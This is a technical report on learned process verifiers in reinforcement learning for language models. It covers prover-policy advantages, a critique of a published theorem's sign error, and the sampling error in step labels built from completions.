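# Learned process verifiers and the error they add to reinforcement learning

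## What a process verifier estimates and why it has to be learned

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more probable. For a mathematics problem, the simplest reward is the outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. But a solution can run to dozens of lines, and a single reward for the final answer doesn't show which lines helped and which did harm. Process-reward training therefore gives each line its own reward. This reward usually comes from a second trained model, called a process verifier or process reward model, whose scores are estimates and are sometimes wrong.

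### A solution as a tree of steps

The language model being trained is the base policy, written π. It generates a solution one step at a time, usually one line per step. The prefix, written $s$, is the problem plus all the steps so far. Like a board position in chess, it is the state from which the next choice is made. Adding step $a$ to prefix $s$ always produces the same next prefix.

Write $R$ for the outcome reward. Three quantities follow from it:

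$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(R=1\mid s,a,\ \pi\text{ finishes the solution})$$

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The Q-value is the chance of success after the step, the value is the chance before it, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the value. All three depend on the policy that completes the solution, because a stronger model can finish correctly from prefixes where a weaker one fails.

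*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) uses the example of solving 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1, y = 7. The probabilities below are made up. Suppose π takes one of three possible first steps and then finishes in one more step.

| First step | Probability under π | $Q^{\pi}$ | $A^{\pi}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first equation, subtract the second | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
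| Claim that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Restate the problem | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The value of the bare problem is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. After the elimination step the value is 0.8, so a correct finish has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and an arithmetic slip has an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The advantages along any path add up to the outcome reward minus the starting value, so they divide the credit for the final result among the steps. For a solution that eliminates and finishes correctly, the starting value plus the advantages is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. For a solution that makes the false claim, then notices and repairs it, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.

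In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the advantages of steps on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most were at or near zero.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Let $J$ be the policy's overall chance of a correct answer. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\;A^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

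The term $\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ is the change in the parameters that makes step $a_h$ more probable. The advantage scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it.

The same formula holds with $Q^{\pi}$ or the plain outcome reward $R$ in place of $A^{\pi}$. The advantage is $Q^{\pi}$ minus the value $V^{\pi}(s)$, which is a baseline, meaning a number that depends on the prefix but not on the step. Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so adding the same number to every step's weight contributes zero on average.

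To see how much in the example, suppose that each opening step has one adjustable number, and that a softmax turns these numbers into the three probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Suppose also that we estimate the gradient for the elimination step from a single sampled solution.

| Weight on the first step | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward $R$ | 0.12 | 0.130 |
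| $R - V^{\pi}$ | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| Exact $Q^{\pi}$ | 0.12 | 0.088 |
| Exact $A^{\pi}$ | 0.12 | 0.004 |

All four weights point the same way on average, but the exact advantage has about a thirtieth of the variance of the raw outcome reward, so training would need about a thirtieth as many samples for an equally steady update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the purpose of process rewards, which replace a sparse signal at the end with more informative step-level advantages. The thirtyfold reduction assumes that the advantages are known.

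### Judging steps by another model's chances

A weak base policy is also a problem because, if it almost never solves the task, its Q-values and advantages are close to zero everywhere. Suppose an early version of π succeeds 4% of the time after the elimination step and 1% of the time after the false claim. Success is four times as likely after the elimination step, but the two Q-values differ by only 0.03.

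Setlur and colleagues propose to measure progress with a different model, the prover policy μ. The quantity $A^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the change in the prover's chance of finishing correctly when the base policy's step joins the prefix. They add it to the ordinary signal with a process weight α, so that the step's weight in the policy gradient becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Say the prover succeeds 40% of the time from the bare problem, 70% after elimination and 10% after the false claim. The two steps then have advantages of +0.3 and −0.3 under the prover. With α = 0.5, the combined signals are 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 and 0.01 − 0.15 = −0.14, so the gap between the steps grows from 0.03 to 0.33.

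The prover has to differ from the base policy for this to work. If μ = π, the signal after subtracting the baseline is $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$, which only scales the ordinary gradient by a constant, as a larger learning rate would. A Best-of-K policy is a convenient choice of prover. It samples K solutions from the base policy and keeps the one that scores highest. If the scoring is perfect and the base policy succeeds with probability $p$, Best-of-K succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so four samples raise a 20% success rate to 59%. A stronger prover is not always better, because one that can solve the problem from any step has an advantage near zero on every step. A theorem in the same paper relates a prover's benefit to how much its advantages vary and how well they agree with those of the base policy.

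The theorem and the accompanying toy experiment assume oracle access, meaning exact values of $Q^{\pi}$ and $A^{\mu}$ for every prefix and step. Setlur and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity, and in the toy experiment they also use it to exclude the errors of learned verifiers. For their experiments on real mathematics problems, they train a process advantage verifier (PAV), a model that estimates $A^{\mu}$.

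### Exact values, rollouts and learned verifiers

The exact Q-value is the total probability of all the completions that end in the right answer, but there are too many completions to add up in practice. With only three candidate steps at each point, a ten-step solution has 59,049 possible forms, and a real language model has far more than three ways to write each line.

Sampling avoids computing the sum but introduces noise. A rollout is a completion sampled from a given prefix, and the fraction of rollouts that end in a correct answer estimates the Q-value. For a true value of 0.5, a hundred rollouts give a standard error of 0.05, and ten thousand give 0.005. Since most advantages are small, a hundred rollouts are often too few to tell whether a step helped. Exact values would require unlimited rollouts from every prefix that training visits, and for $Q^{\pi}$ the rollouts would have to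 be repeated after each update because π changes. With a fixed prover, earlier estimates stay valid, but the base policy keeps producing new prefixes that have not been evaluated.

Kazemnejad and colleagues nevertheless use fresh rollouts during training. At each step of a sampled solution, they feed the partial text back to the current policy, draw a few completions and average the results. The estimate is unbiased for any number of completions, so although individual values are off, the errors average out over many updates. Generation takes longer because every training solution needs many auxiliary ones.

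A learned verifier requires most of that work in advance. Its developers collect labels for many prefixes and fit a model to them, which can then score every step of a new solution in a single pass over the text. The verifier can also score prefixes that were not in its training data by generalising from similar ones, but this generalisation introduces a source of error that rollouts do not have. If the verifier overrates some type of step, it will do so each time that type appears, and averaging over more solutions does not help. Kazemnejad and colleagues found a severe case in value networks, which are similar to process verifiers but are trained alongside the policy to predict $V^{\pi}$. These networks were often biased and ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

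A process verifier has to be learned only if it is used at deployment. During training, the answer key is available, so rollouts can still estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, and the reason to use a learned model is to save compute. At deployment, there is no answer key to check the rollouts against, so choosing between partial solutions to a new problem requires a model that predicts success from the text.

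### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

The early process verifiers were trained to predict human labels of whether each step was correct, not to estimate Q-values. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in model-generated solutions to grade-school problems. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct" and every later step "incorrect", which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scaled this up to about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with each step marked positive, neutral or negative. By using their verifier to choose among many candidate solutions to each problem, they solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so this result is evidence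 about ranking finished solutions, not about using process rewards in training.

A correctness verifier and a success-predicting verifier can disagree about the same line. The false claim in the example makes the prefix incorrect from then on, a rule that *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) includes in its formal definition of a correct prefix. The chance of success after the false claim is still 0.2, and it jumps if the model identifies the mistake. Conversely, restating the problem is correct but makes no progress, and a valid manipulation that leads to messy algebra can lower the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues favor predicting success because the aim is a correct final answer, and a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find one. Someone who also wants the reasoning to be sound, as a teacher would, might choose differently.

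On easy problems the two targets may be nearly the same. Uesato and colleagues trained a second verifier only on whether the final answer was correct, and had it make a prediction after each step. Its predictions agreed with the human correctness labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that such a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, and they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

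Researchers made success prediction a deliberate target when they wanted to do without annotators. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer and labelled each step from eight sampled completions. Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, independently arrived at much the same procedure. The name "process reward model" has since been used both for verifiers that judge whether a step is correct and for verifiers that predict success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects to mixing the two and reserves the name for models that judge whether the current step is correct, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the prefix's probability of success. Readers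 therefore have to check which of the two a score is meant to be.

Neither kind improved reinforcement learning much at first. Uesato and colleagues found that training against the human-labelled process verifier gave a final-answer error of 12.9%, compared with 12.7% for the outcome-trained one, when a verifier also chose among 96 samples at the end. When the model produced a single greedy answer, the error was 34.4% with process training and 31.2% with outcome training. Peiyi Wang and colleagues did find gains of 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over a learned outcome model, across two 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which built its reward model in the same way, also reported an advantage for step-level rewards. Setlur and colleagues, citing that work, put the benefit of automated process rewards in reinforcement learning at 1 to 2%, small enough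 to raise doubts about the approach.

They attribute the earlier rewards' small gains to measuring the base policy's own prospects, which the policy gradient already takes into account. This is plausible, and the algebra for μ = π supports it. But those rewards also came from learned verifiers, and poor estimates of a good target could have produced equally small gains. The exact-value analysis cannot separate the two explanations, because it sets the verifier error to zero. Let ε be that error, the estimate minus the true value. A policy trained with a PAV then follows $Q^{\pi}+\alpha(A^{\mu}+\varepsilon)$, where ε varies from step to step and can shift as the policy moves away from the solutions in the verifier's training data.

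## What was shown with exact advantages

Setlur and colleagues support their process reward with a simulation and a theorem, both of which use exact advantages. In the simulation, adding a prover's advantages to the outcome signal cut the number of training updates more than tenfold, which is real but narrow evidence for the reward. They use the theorem, which bounds how much a single update improves the base policy, to explain which provers help. The theorem's proof contains a sign error, and the correct formula for the gain from one update does not include the quantity that the theorem puts first.

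### A planted sequence of tokens

The task in the simulation is to produce a hidden sequence, which Setlur and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5. The policy writes up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15, one of which ends the text. Each token counts as one step. The reward is 1 if the hidden sequence appears anywhere in the output and 0 otherwise. Five tokens drawn uniformly at random would match the sequence about once in 760,000 tries, so a policy trained on the outcome reward alone has very few successes to learn from.

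The prover is a short program with the hidden sequence built in. Whenever the latest tokens match the start of the sequence, the program gives the next correct token a weight set by γ, the prover's strength, and treats all other tokens alike. Its success rate rises towards 1 as γ grows. The base policy is a small neural network with three layers of 128 units. Brief supervised training on 3,200 samples from the same kind of program, with γ = 5, gives it a weak initial tendency towards the right tokens.

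Each update uses a batch of 64 sequences and weights every sampled token by $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$ with α = 1. The comparison run sets α = 0, which leaves only the outcome signal. The preprint calls its access to true values "(almost) oracle" because each value is a noisy but unbiased average over more than 100 rollouts.

Setlur and colleagues report that with a prover of strength γ = 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates, while training on the outcome reward alone needed more than 10,000. (The preprint gave 350 updates for the run with the prover.) A prover with γ = 10 sometimes fails, so the policy ended up better than the prover, which it could not have done by copying the prover.

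A made-up example shows how the process reward helps. Suppose the prover picks the next correct token with probability 0.4, and ignore its small chance of restarting the sequence. From the prefix 3, 6, 0 it needs two more correct tokens, so its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the base policy adds the correct 3, the prover's chance rises to 0.4, so the token's advantage is +0.24. A wrong token's advantage is −0.16. The policy therefore gets a training signal for the fourth token even when the fifth is wrong and the outcome reward is 0.

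If the prover is much stronger, this signal nearly disappears. Suppose it picks the next correct token with probability 0.99. After a wrong fourth token, six positions remain, which is enough to write the whole sequence again. The prover succeeds at that about 95% of the time, so the mistake lowers its chance of success by at most 0.05. A prover that picks the correct token only 10% of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the sequence after the first token, so its advantages at early steps are also close to zero.

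Setlur and colleagues found this pattern when they varied γ. The process reward improved on the outcome reward only for γ between 8 and 15, and outside that range the prover's advantages were near zero on most prefixes. On five samples from the base policy, the advantages were much larger for γ = 10 than for γ = 100.

The process reward also made repeated sampling more effective. After 100 updates, when neither policy was fully trained, the chance that at least one of N samples contained the hidden sequence grew five times faster with N for the policy that had received process rewards. According to Setlur and colleagues, this policy, unlike the other, had learned to write parts of the sequence, which made a complete match more likely.

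The tenfold reduction is in the number of updates and excludes the compute needed to obtain the values. For a batch of 64 sequences with ten tokens each, 100 rollouts from every prefix would require 64,000 completions per update for the base policy alone. That is feasible with such short sequences and a small network. The prover is also unusually convenient, since the answer was known when it was built and a single number sets its strength.

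### The published bound on a single update

The theorem concerns the natural policy gradient, a version of the policy gradient that measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. Setlur and colleagues apply it to a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible step at every prefix. The update from π to a new policy π′ is then

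$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[A^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)]\big)}{Z(s)}$$

Here η is the learning rate (the paper writes it as γ, which it also uses for the prover's strength), and $Z(s)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each step becomes more or less probable according to its combined advantage.

Theorem 3.1 sets α = 1 and states that, for a small learning rate, there is a positive constant $C$ such that

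$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]\;\ge\; C\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

where ρ is a distribution over prefixes. The left side is the average rise in the chance of success. The variance on the right measures how differently the prover rates the steps that the base policy might take, which Setlur and colleagues call distinguishability. The last term measures alignment: it is positive when the prover and the base policy tend to agree on which steps are good. On this account, a good prover separates the base policy's steps clearly and doesn't contradict the base policy too much.

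The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the simulation.

| | Simulation | Theorem 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small neural network | One adjustable number per prefix and step |
| Values | Averages of over 100 rollouts | Exact |
| Steps that receive a value | Those the policy samples | Every possible step |
| Number of updates | Up to 10,000 | One |

In a tabular policy, an update at one prefix does not directly change the probabilities at another. A language model shares its parameters across all prefixes, so learning about one line changes how it writes others. The update also uses the value of every possible next line, including lines the policy has never written. As a result, $Z(s)$ cancels the difference between the prover's Q-values and its advantages, which is the same for every step at a prefix, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either as the reward. Setlur and colleagues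 acknowledge this and argue for advantages on other grounds.

They then apply the theorem to Best-of-K provers. When $Q^{\pi}$ is small, the Best-of-K success rate $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$ is close to $KQ^{\pi}$. Multiplying every value by K multiplies the variance by $K^2$. They therefore remark that, when all the Q-values are of order 1/K or smaller, a Best-of-K prover increases distinguishability by a factor of order $K^2$ and worsens alignment by at most a factor of order K. If the theorem held, a weak base policy would gain a great deal from a moderately large K.

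### The gain from one update

For exact values, the gain can be calculated directly. Since the advantages along any solution add up to the outcome reward minus the starting value, they also do so for a solution that the updated policy π′ writes. Averaging over the solutions of π′ turns the outcome reward into the new policy's chance of success:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_h A^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

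This is the performance difference lemma, which Setlur and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford (2002). The new policy generates the solutions, and each solution's score is the sum of its advantages under the old policy. If the two policies are the same, the sum is zero on average, because the advantages at each prefix average to zero under the policy that defines them.

For a small learning rate, the exponential in the update is nearly a straight line, so

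$$\pi'(a\mid s)\approx\pi(a\mid s)\Big[1+\eta\big(A^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,[A^{\mu}(s,a)-m(s)]\big)\Big]$$

where $m(s)$ is the average of the prover's advantages over the base policy's possible steps. Multiply this by $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ and add over all steps. The 1 in the brackets contributes nothing, because $A^{\pi}$ averages to zero. What remains is η times the variance of $A^{\pi}$ plus ηα times its covariance with $A^{\mu}$. The new policy also visits slightly different prefixes, but this only affects terms of order η². The gain is therefore

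$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \mathrm{Var}(A^{\pi})+\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})\Big]+O(\eta^2)$$

with the variance and covariance taken over the base policy's possible steps at each prefix.

The first term is the gain from outcome rewards alone. The prover contributes only through the covariance, so the variance of $A^{\mu}$ does not appear. The covariance equals the theorem's alignment term because $A^{\pi}$ averages to zero. As a check, setting μ = π gives (1 + α) times the gain from outcome rewards alone.

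A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. A prover that separates steps more sharply therefore helps if it agrees with the base policy about which steps are better, but the benefit is proportional to how much the base policy's own chances of success vary between steps. If the base policy almost always fails whichever step it takes, that variation is tiny, and even an excellent prover adds little to the gain from the next update, although very weak base policies were the main reason for introducing a prover. With a learned verifier, the covariance contains the error ε as well as $A^{\mu}$.

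The covariance can also be negative. Suppose that at a prefix the base policy takes each of two steps with probability 1/2, and that the steps have advantages of +0.01 and −0.01 under the base policy but −0.25 and +0.25 under the prover. At α = 1 the prefix contributes 0.0001 − 0.0025 = −0.0024 to the gain per unit of learning rate, because the update makes the worse step more likely. The expression in Theorem 3.1 gives 0.0625 − 0.0025 = +0.06 for the same prefix.

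### The sign change in the published proof

The theorem and the formula above can't both be right, so one of the derivations must contain a mistake. A correction might exist, but a February 2026 copy of the public record for Setlur and colleagues' preprint shows only the original version of 10 October 2024, and the 2025 conference version repeats the same steps. The following check is original to this report and has had no outside review.

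Setlur and colleagues also begin with the performance difference lemma. They rearrange the update rule to express $A^{\pi}$ in terms of the old and new probabilities, and substitute the result. At each prefix, with α = 1, this gives their equation 19:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A^{\pi}]=\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)+\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A^{\mu}]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is never negative. They drop it, which is legitimate in a lower bound. They then use Jensen's inequality to show that $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A^{\mu}]$, which is also correct. These two steps leave the bound

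$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A^{\pi}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A^{\mu}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A^{\mu}]$$

The right side of equation 23 has the opposite sign, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A^{\mu}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A^{\mu}]$. For a small learning rate η, this difference equals η times the sum of the variance of $A^{\mu}$ and its covariance with $A^{\pi}$, which is how the variance enters the theorem.

With the correct sign, the argument shows only that the gain is at least *minus* that amount. This is true, but it doesn't show that the policy improves. The trouble is that the terms dropped along the way are as large as those that remain. The divergence term and the slack in Jensen's inequality each come to about half of η times the variance of $A^{\pi}+A^{\mu}$. Restoring both gives

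$$\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(A^{\pi}+A^{\mu})-\eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\mu})+\mathrm{Cov}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})\big]=\eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\pi})+\mathrm{Cov}(A^{\mu},A^{\pi})\big]$$

which agrees with the direct calculation. The prover's variance cancels.

Another discrepancy is that the appendix's last two equations have a minus sign before the alignment term, where the theorem has a plus. The equation just before them has a plus, so the minus looks like a typo. Correcting it would make the appendix match the theorem but would not fix the earlier mistake.

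### A two-step test

A small example shows the size of the discrepancy. The base policy first chooses step *a* or step *b* with equal probability. Success is impossible after *b*. The base policy finishes correctly after *a* with probability $p$, and the prover does so with probability 0.5. The process weight α is 1.

At the first step, the base policy's chances of success are $p$ after *a* and 0 after *b*, so its advantages are $+p/2$ and $-p/2$, and their variance is $p^2/4$. The prover's chances are 0.5 and 0, so its advantages have a variance of 0.0625. The covariance between the two sets of advantages is $p/8$. Half of all solutions go on to a finishing step that can succeed. The variance and the covariance at that step are both $p(1-p)$, so each contributes $p(1-p)/2$ after weighting by one half, for a total of $p(1-p)$.

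| Per unit of learning rate | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First step, variance of $A^{\pi}$ | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |
| First step, covariance of $A^{\mu}$ and $A^{\pi}$ | 0.00125 | 0.000125 |
| Finishing step, both terms | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Total gain | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| Variance of $A^{\mu}$ at the first step | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

When the base policy becomes ten times weaker, the gain also falls by a factor of ten, but the prover's variance stays the same. If ρ lies almost entirely on the opening prefix, the theorem can hold for $p$ = 0.01 only if $C$ is below about 0.18, and for $p$ = 0.001 only if it is below about 0.018. The largest permissible $C$ approaches zero as $p$ does, so no constant independent of the policy can make the bound hold. If $C$ may shrink with the policy, the theorem no longer establishes how much gain a given prover variance guarantees.

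The full update gives nearly the same result as the approximation for small learning rates. With $p$ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the full update raises the policy's overall success rate from 0.5% to 0.5113%, while the approximation gives 0.5112%.

The prover helps here, but less than the table might suggest. At $p$ = 0.01, it more than doubles the gain, which would be 0.0050 without it. Most of the increase comes from the finishing step, where the prover's advantages differ from the base policy's only by a baseline and so have the same effect as a larger learning rate. Doubling the learning rate without a prover would give a gain of 0.00995. The prover itself matters at the first step, where it raises the gain about fiftyfold, but only from 0.000025 to 0.001275.

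The same example undermines a companion result, Proposition F.1, which Setlur and colleagues use to argue that a weak prover can improve a stronger base policy. Roughly, under this result, one update gains at least on the order of δ² if the two policies' values differ by δ, their Q-values differ by a similar amount, and the prover's advantages vary more than the base policy's. If the prover also chooses equally between *a* and *b*, δ is close to 0.25 for any small $p$, so the guaranteed gain stays at about 0.06 times a constant, but the actual gain vanishes as $p$ shrinks. A weaker prover can still help a stronger policy, but it must have a positive covariance with that policy, and a large variance doesn't guarantee this.

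For Best-of-K provers, the corrected formula implies a smaller benefit than the remark does. The remark assumes that every Q-value is small, so it can only apply before the last step of a correct solution, where the Q-value is 1. At those earlier steps, $A^{\mu}$ is roughly $KA^{\pi}$ plus a baseline, and the contribution to the gain is about (1 + αK) times the variance of $A^{\pi}$. The benefit therefore grows in proportion to K, not K², and a larger learning rate at those steps would have the same effect. Alignment does not get worse, because $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$ always rises with $Q^{\pi}$, so the steps at any prefix rank in the same order under a Best-of-K prover as under the base policy.

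A Best-of-K prover changes how much weight different prefixes receive. It multiplies a small difference between two Q-values by about $K(1-Q^{\pi})^{K-1}$. For K = 4, this factor is 3.4 when the policy's chance of success is near 0.05, 0.5 when it is near 0.5, and 0.004 when it is near 0.9. The prover therefore adds most to the signal where the policy is likely to fail, and almost nothing where it is likely to succeed. This weighting is a sensible use of process rewards and a better reason for choosing a moderate K than the variance argument.

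### Many updates, and steps the policy has not tried

The error in the proof does not affect the simulation. Setlur and colleagues measured the simulation's result over thousands of updates, and a process reward can help over that many updates even if it adds little to the gain from the first one. It can make the policy reach better prefixes more often, and later updates can then learn from what follows those prefixes.

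The planted sequence shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the base policy picks each of the five correct tokens with probability 0.2. It then generates the whole sequence with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,100 attempts. If process rewards raise the probability to 0.9 for only the first three tokens, the chance becomes 0.9³ × 0.2², or about 2.9%. The policy now succeeds about 90 times as often, and it can learn the remaining two tokens from the outcome reward.

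A formula for one update cannot capture this, so proofs about the benefit of a reward may need to follow the policy throughout training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which studies policy gradients with imperfect rewards, includes a proof that does this for a different question. The proof bounds the probability of the best answer relative to that of a bad answer at every update, and its conclusion follows from the bound over the whole path.

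Even a theorem about many updates would not cover the main use of a prover if it still assumed exact values for every step. A weak policy rarely samples a correct solution, and until it does, the outcome reward is always 0. The idealised update avoids this problem because it uses the value of the correct step whether or not the policy has ever sampled it.

In the two-step example, without any prover, each update adds η to the log-odds of a correct finish after *a*, however small $p$ is. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chance of a correct finish passes one half after 46 updates if it starts at 0.01, and after 70 if it starts at 0.001. A policy that learns from its own samples would need an average of 200 attempts to find its first correct solution when the chance starts at 0.01, and 2,000 when it starts at 0.001.

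When the policy has to sample, a prover can supply information much sooner. If the prover chooses equally between *a* and *b*, its advantage is +0.25 for *a* and −0.25 for *b*. The base policy receives one of these rewards on every attempt, even when it fails, so it can learn to choose *a* before it first solves the problem. In such a short task, this at most doubles the success rate, because the policy still has to find the correct finish by sampling. The planted-sequence task has several early tokens to learn this way, and the policy receives rewards only for tokens it has sampled. The simulation therefore includes the exploration problem that the theorem's assumptions remove, and is better evidence than the theorem that a prover can help.

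## Labelling steps by sampling completions

Developers sample completions to label the prefixes used to train a verifier that predicts success. The labels contain random error, which shrinks as the number of completions grows. They can also contain systematic error from the model that writes the completions, and sampling more completions does not reduce this error.

### From solutions to labels

The work starts with problems whose answers are known. A model writes several complete solutions to each problem, called seed solutions, and the developers cut every seed solution after each step, so that a ten-step solution gives ten prefixes. From each prefix a model, the completer, writes $n$ completions, and a simple program compares their final answers with the answer key. If $M$ of the $n$ answers are correct, the label is

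$$\hat Q=\frac{M}{n}.$$

For a PAV, the completer is the prover μ, so the label estimates $Q^{\mu}$. Setlur and colleagues also take the seed solutions from the prover. They train the verifier on values rather than advantages, and a step's advantage is its predicted value minus the previous step's.

In the equations example, if the prover samples 20 completions after each step, on average 14 would succeed after the elimination step and 2 after the false claim, but a particular run might give 12 and 4. Labelling one ten-step solution this way takes 200 completions.

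### The standard error of a label

A completion succeeds with probability $Q$, so its outcome, 1 or 0, has variance $Q(1-Q)$. Averaging $n$ independent completions divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the label and the true value, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat Q)=\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{n}}.$$

For $Q$ = 0.3 and $n$ = 20, the standard error of the value estimate is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10. An advantage is the difference between two value estimates, so their variances add. If both values are near 0.3, the standard error of the advantage is √(2 × 0.21/20), or about 0.145. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 2 × 0.21/0.05² = 168 completions per prefix, or 1,680 for a ten-step solution.

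Most advantages are smaller than these errors. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.35. With 20 completions sampled before the step and 20 after it, the step appears harmful about 31% of the time and appears to make no difference another 13% of the time. Consecutive steps also share the estimate made between them. If that estimate is 0.1 too high, the earlier step looks 0.1 better than it is and the later one looks 0.1 worse.

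A Best-of-K prover does not make small differences between Q-values easier to distinguish from sampling error. A developer can calculate the prover's values from the base policy's completions, but the calculation multiplies the differences and the errors by the same factor. For K = 4 and $Q^{\pi}$ = 0.3, the factor is 1.4, so the standard error from 20 completions rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that no unbiased estimate based only on the $n$ outcomes has a lower variance than the fraction correct. An improvement must therefore use other information. Their method uses the completions from the next prefix of the same seed solution, which the developers need anyway. The value of a prefix $s$ is the average of the values of all the prefixes that could follow it. If the completer wrote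 the next step, the estimate at the next prefix $s'$ is therefore also an unbiased estimate for $s$, and so is a weighted average of the two:

$$(1-w)\,\hat V(s)+w\,\hat V(s').$$

The best weight $w$ depends on how much the values of the possible next prefixes differ. For a prefix with a value of 0.3 and eight completions at each point, $\hat V(s)$ has a variance of 0.026. If the next values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best weight is 0.43 and the combined estimate is as accurate as one from 14 completions. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the best weight is 0.2 and the combined estimate is as accurate as one from ten completions. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, eight completions with their method were about as accurate as ten without it.

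In practice the spread of the next values is unknown, so the method approximates it from the verifier's own predictions and assumes a normal distribution. When the resulting verifier chose among 32 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 2.2 points higher than the same verifier without variance reduction.

The method works less well for estimating advantages. It pulls a prefix's label towards the value of the step that came next in the seed solution, which multiplies the expected difference between the prefix's label and that step's label by $1-w$. The pull averages out over many different next steps from the same prefix, but beyond the first few lines most prefixes occur in only one seed solution.

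### Soft and hard labels

The fraction $M/n$ is a soft label. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, contrast it with the hard label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Developers who want to classify steps as correct or incorrect often prefer hard labels. They reason that a prefix is probably still sound if some completion from it reaches the right answer.

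A hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-Q)^n$, which rises quickly with both $Q$ and $n$.

| True chance of success | Marked good with 8 completions | Marked good with 16 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The false claim would therefore get a hard label of "good" 57% of the time with eight completions by the prover, and 81% of the time with sixteen. More completions make a soft label more accurate but a hard label more lenient. With unlimited completions, the hard label would be "good" for every step from which success is possible at all.

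The average hard label, $1-(1-Q)^n$, is also the success rate of a Best-of-n policy with perfect scoring. A verifier that fits hard labels from eight completions therefore estimates the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. This is a poor target for measuring progress on all but the hardest prefixes, because a step that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the average hard label only from 0.94 to 1.00.

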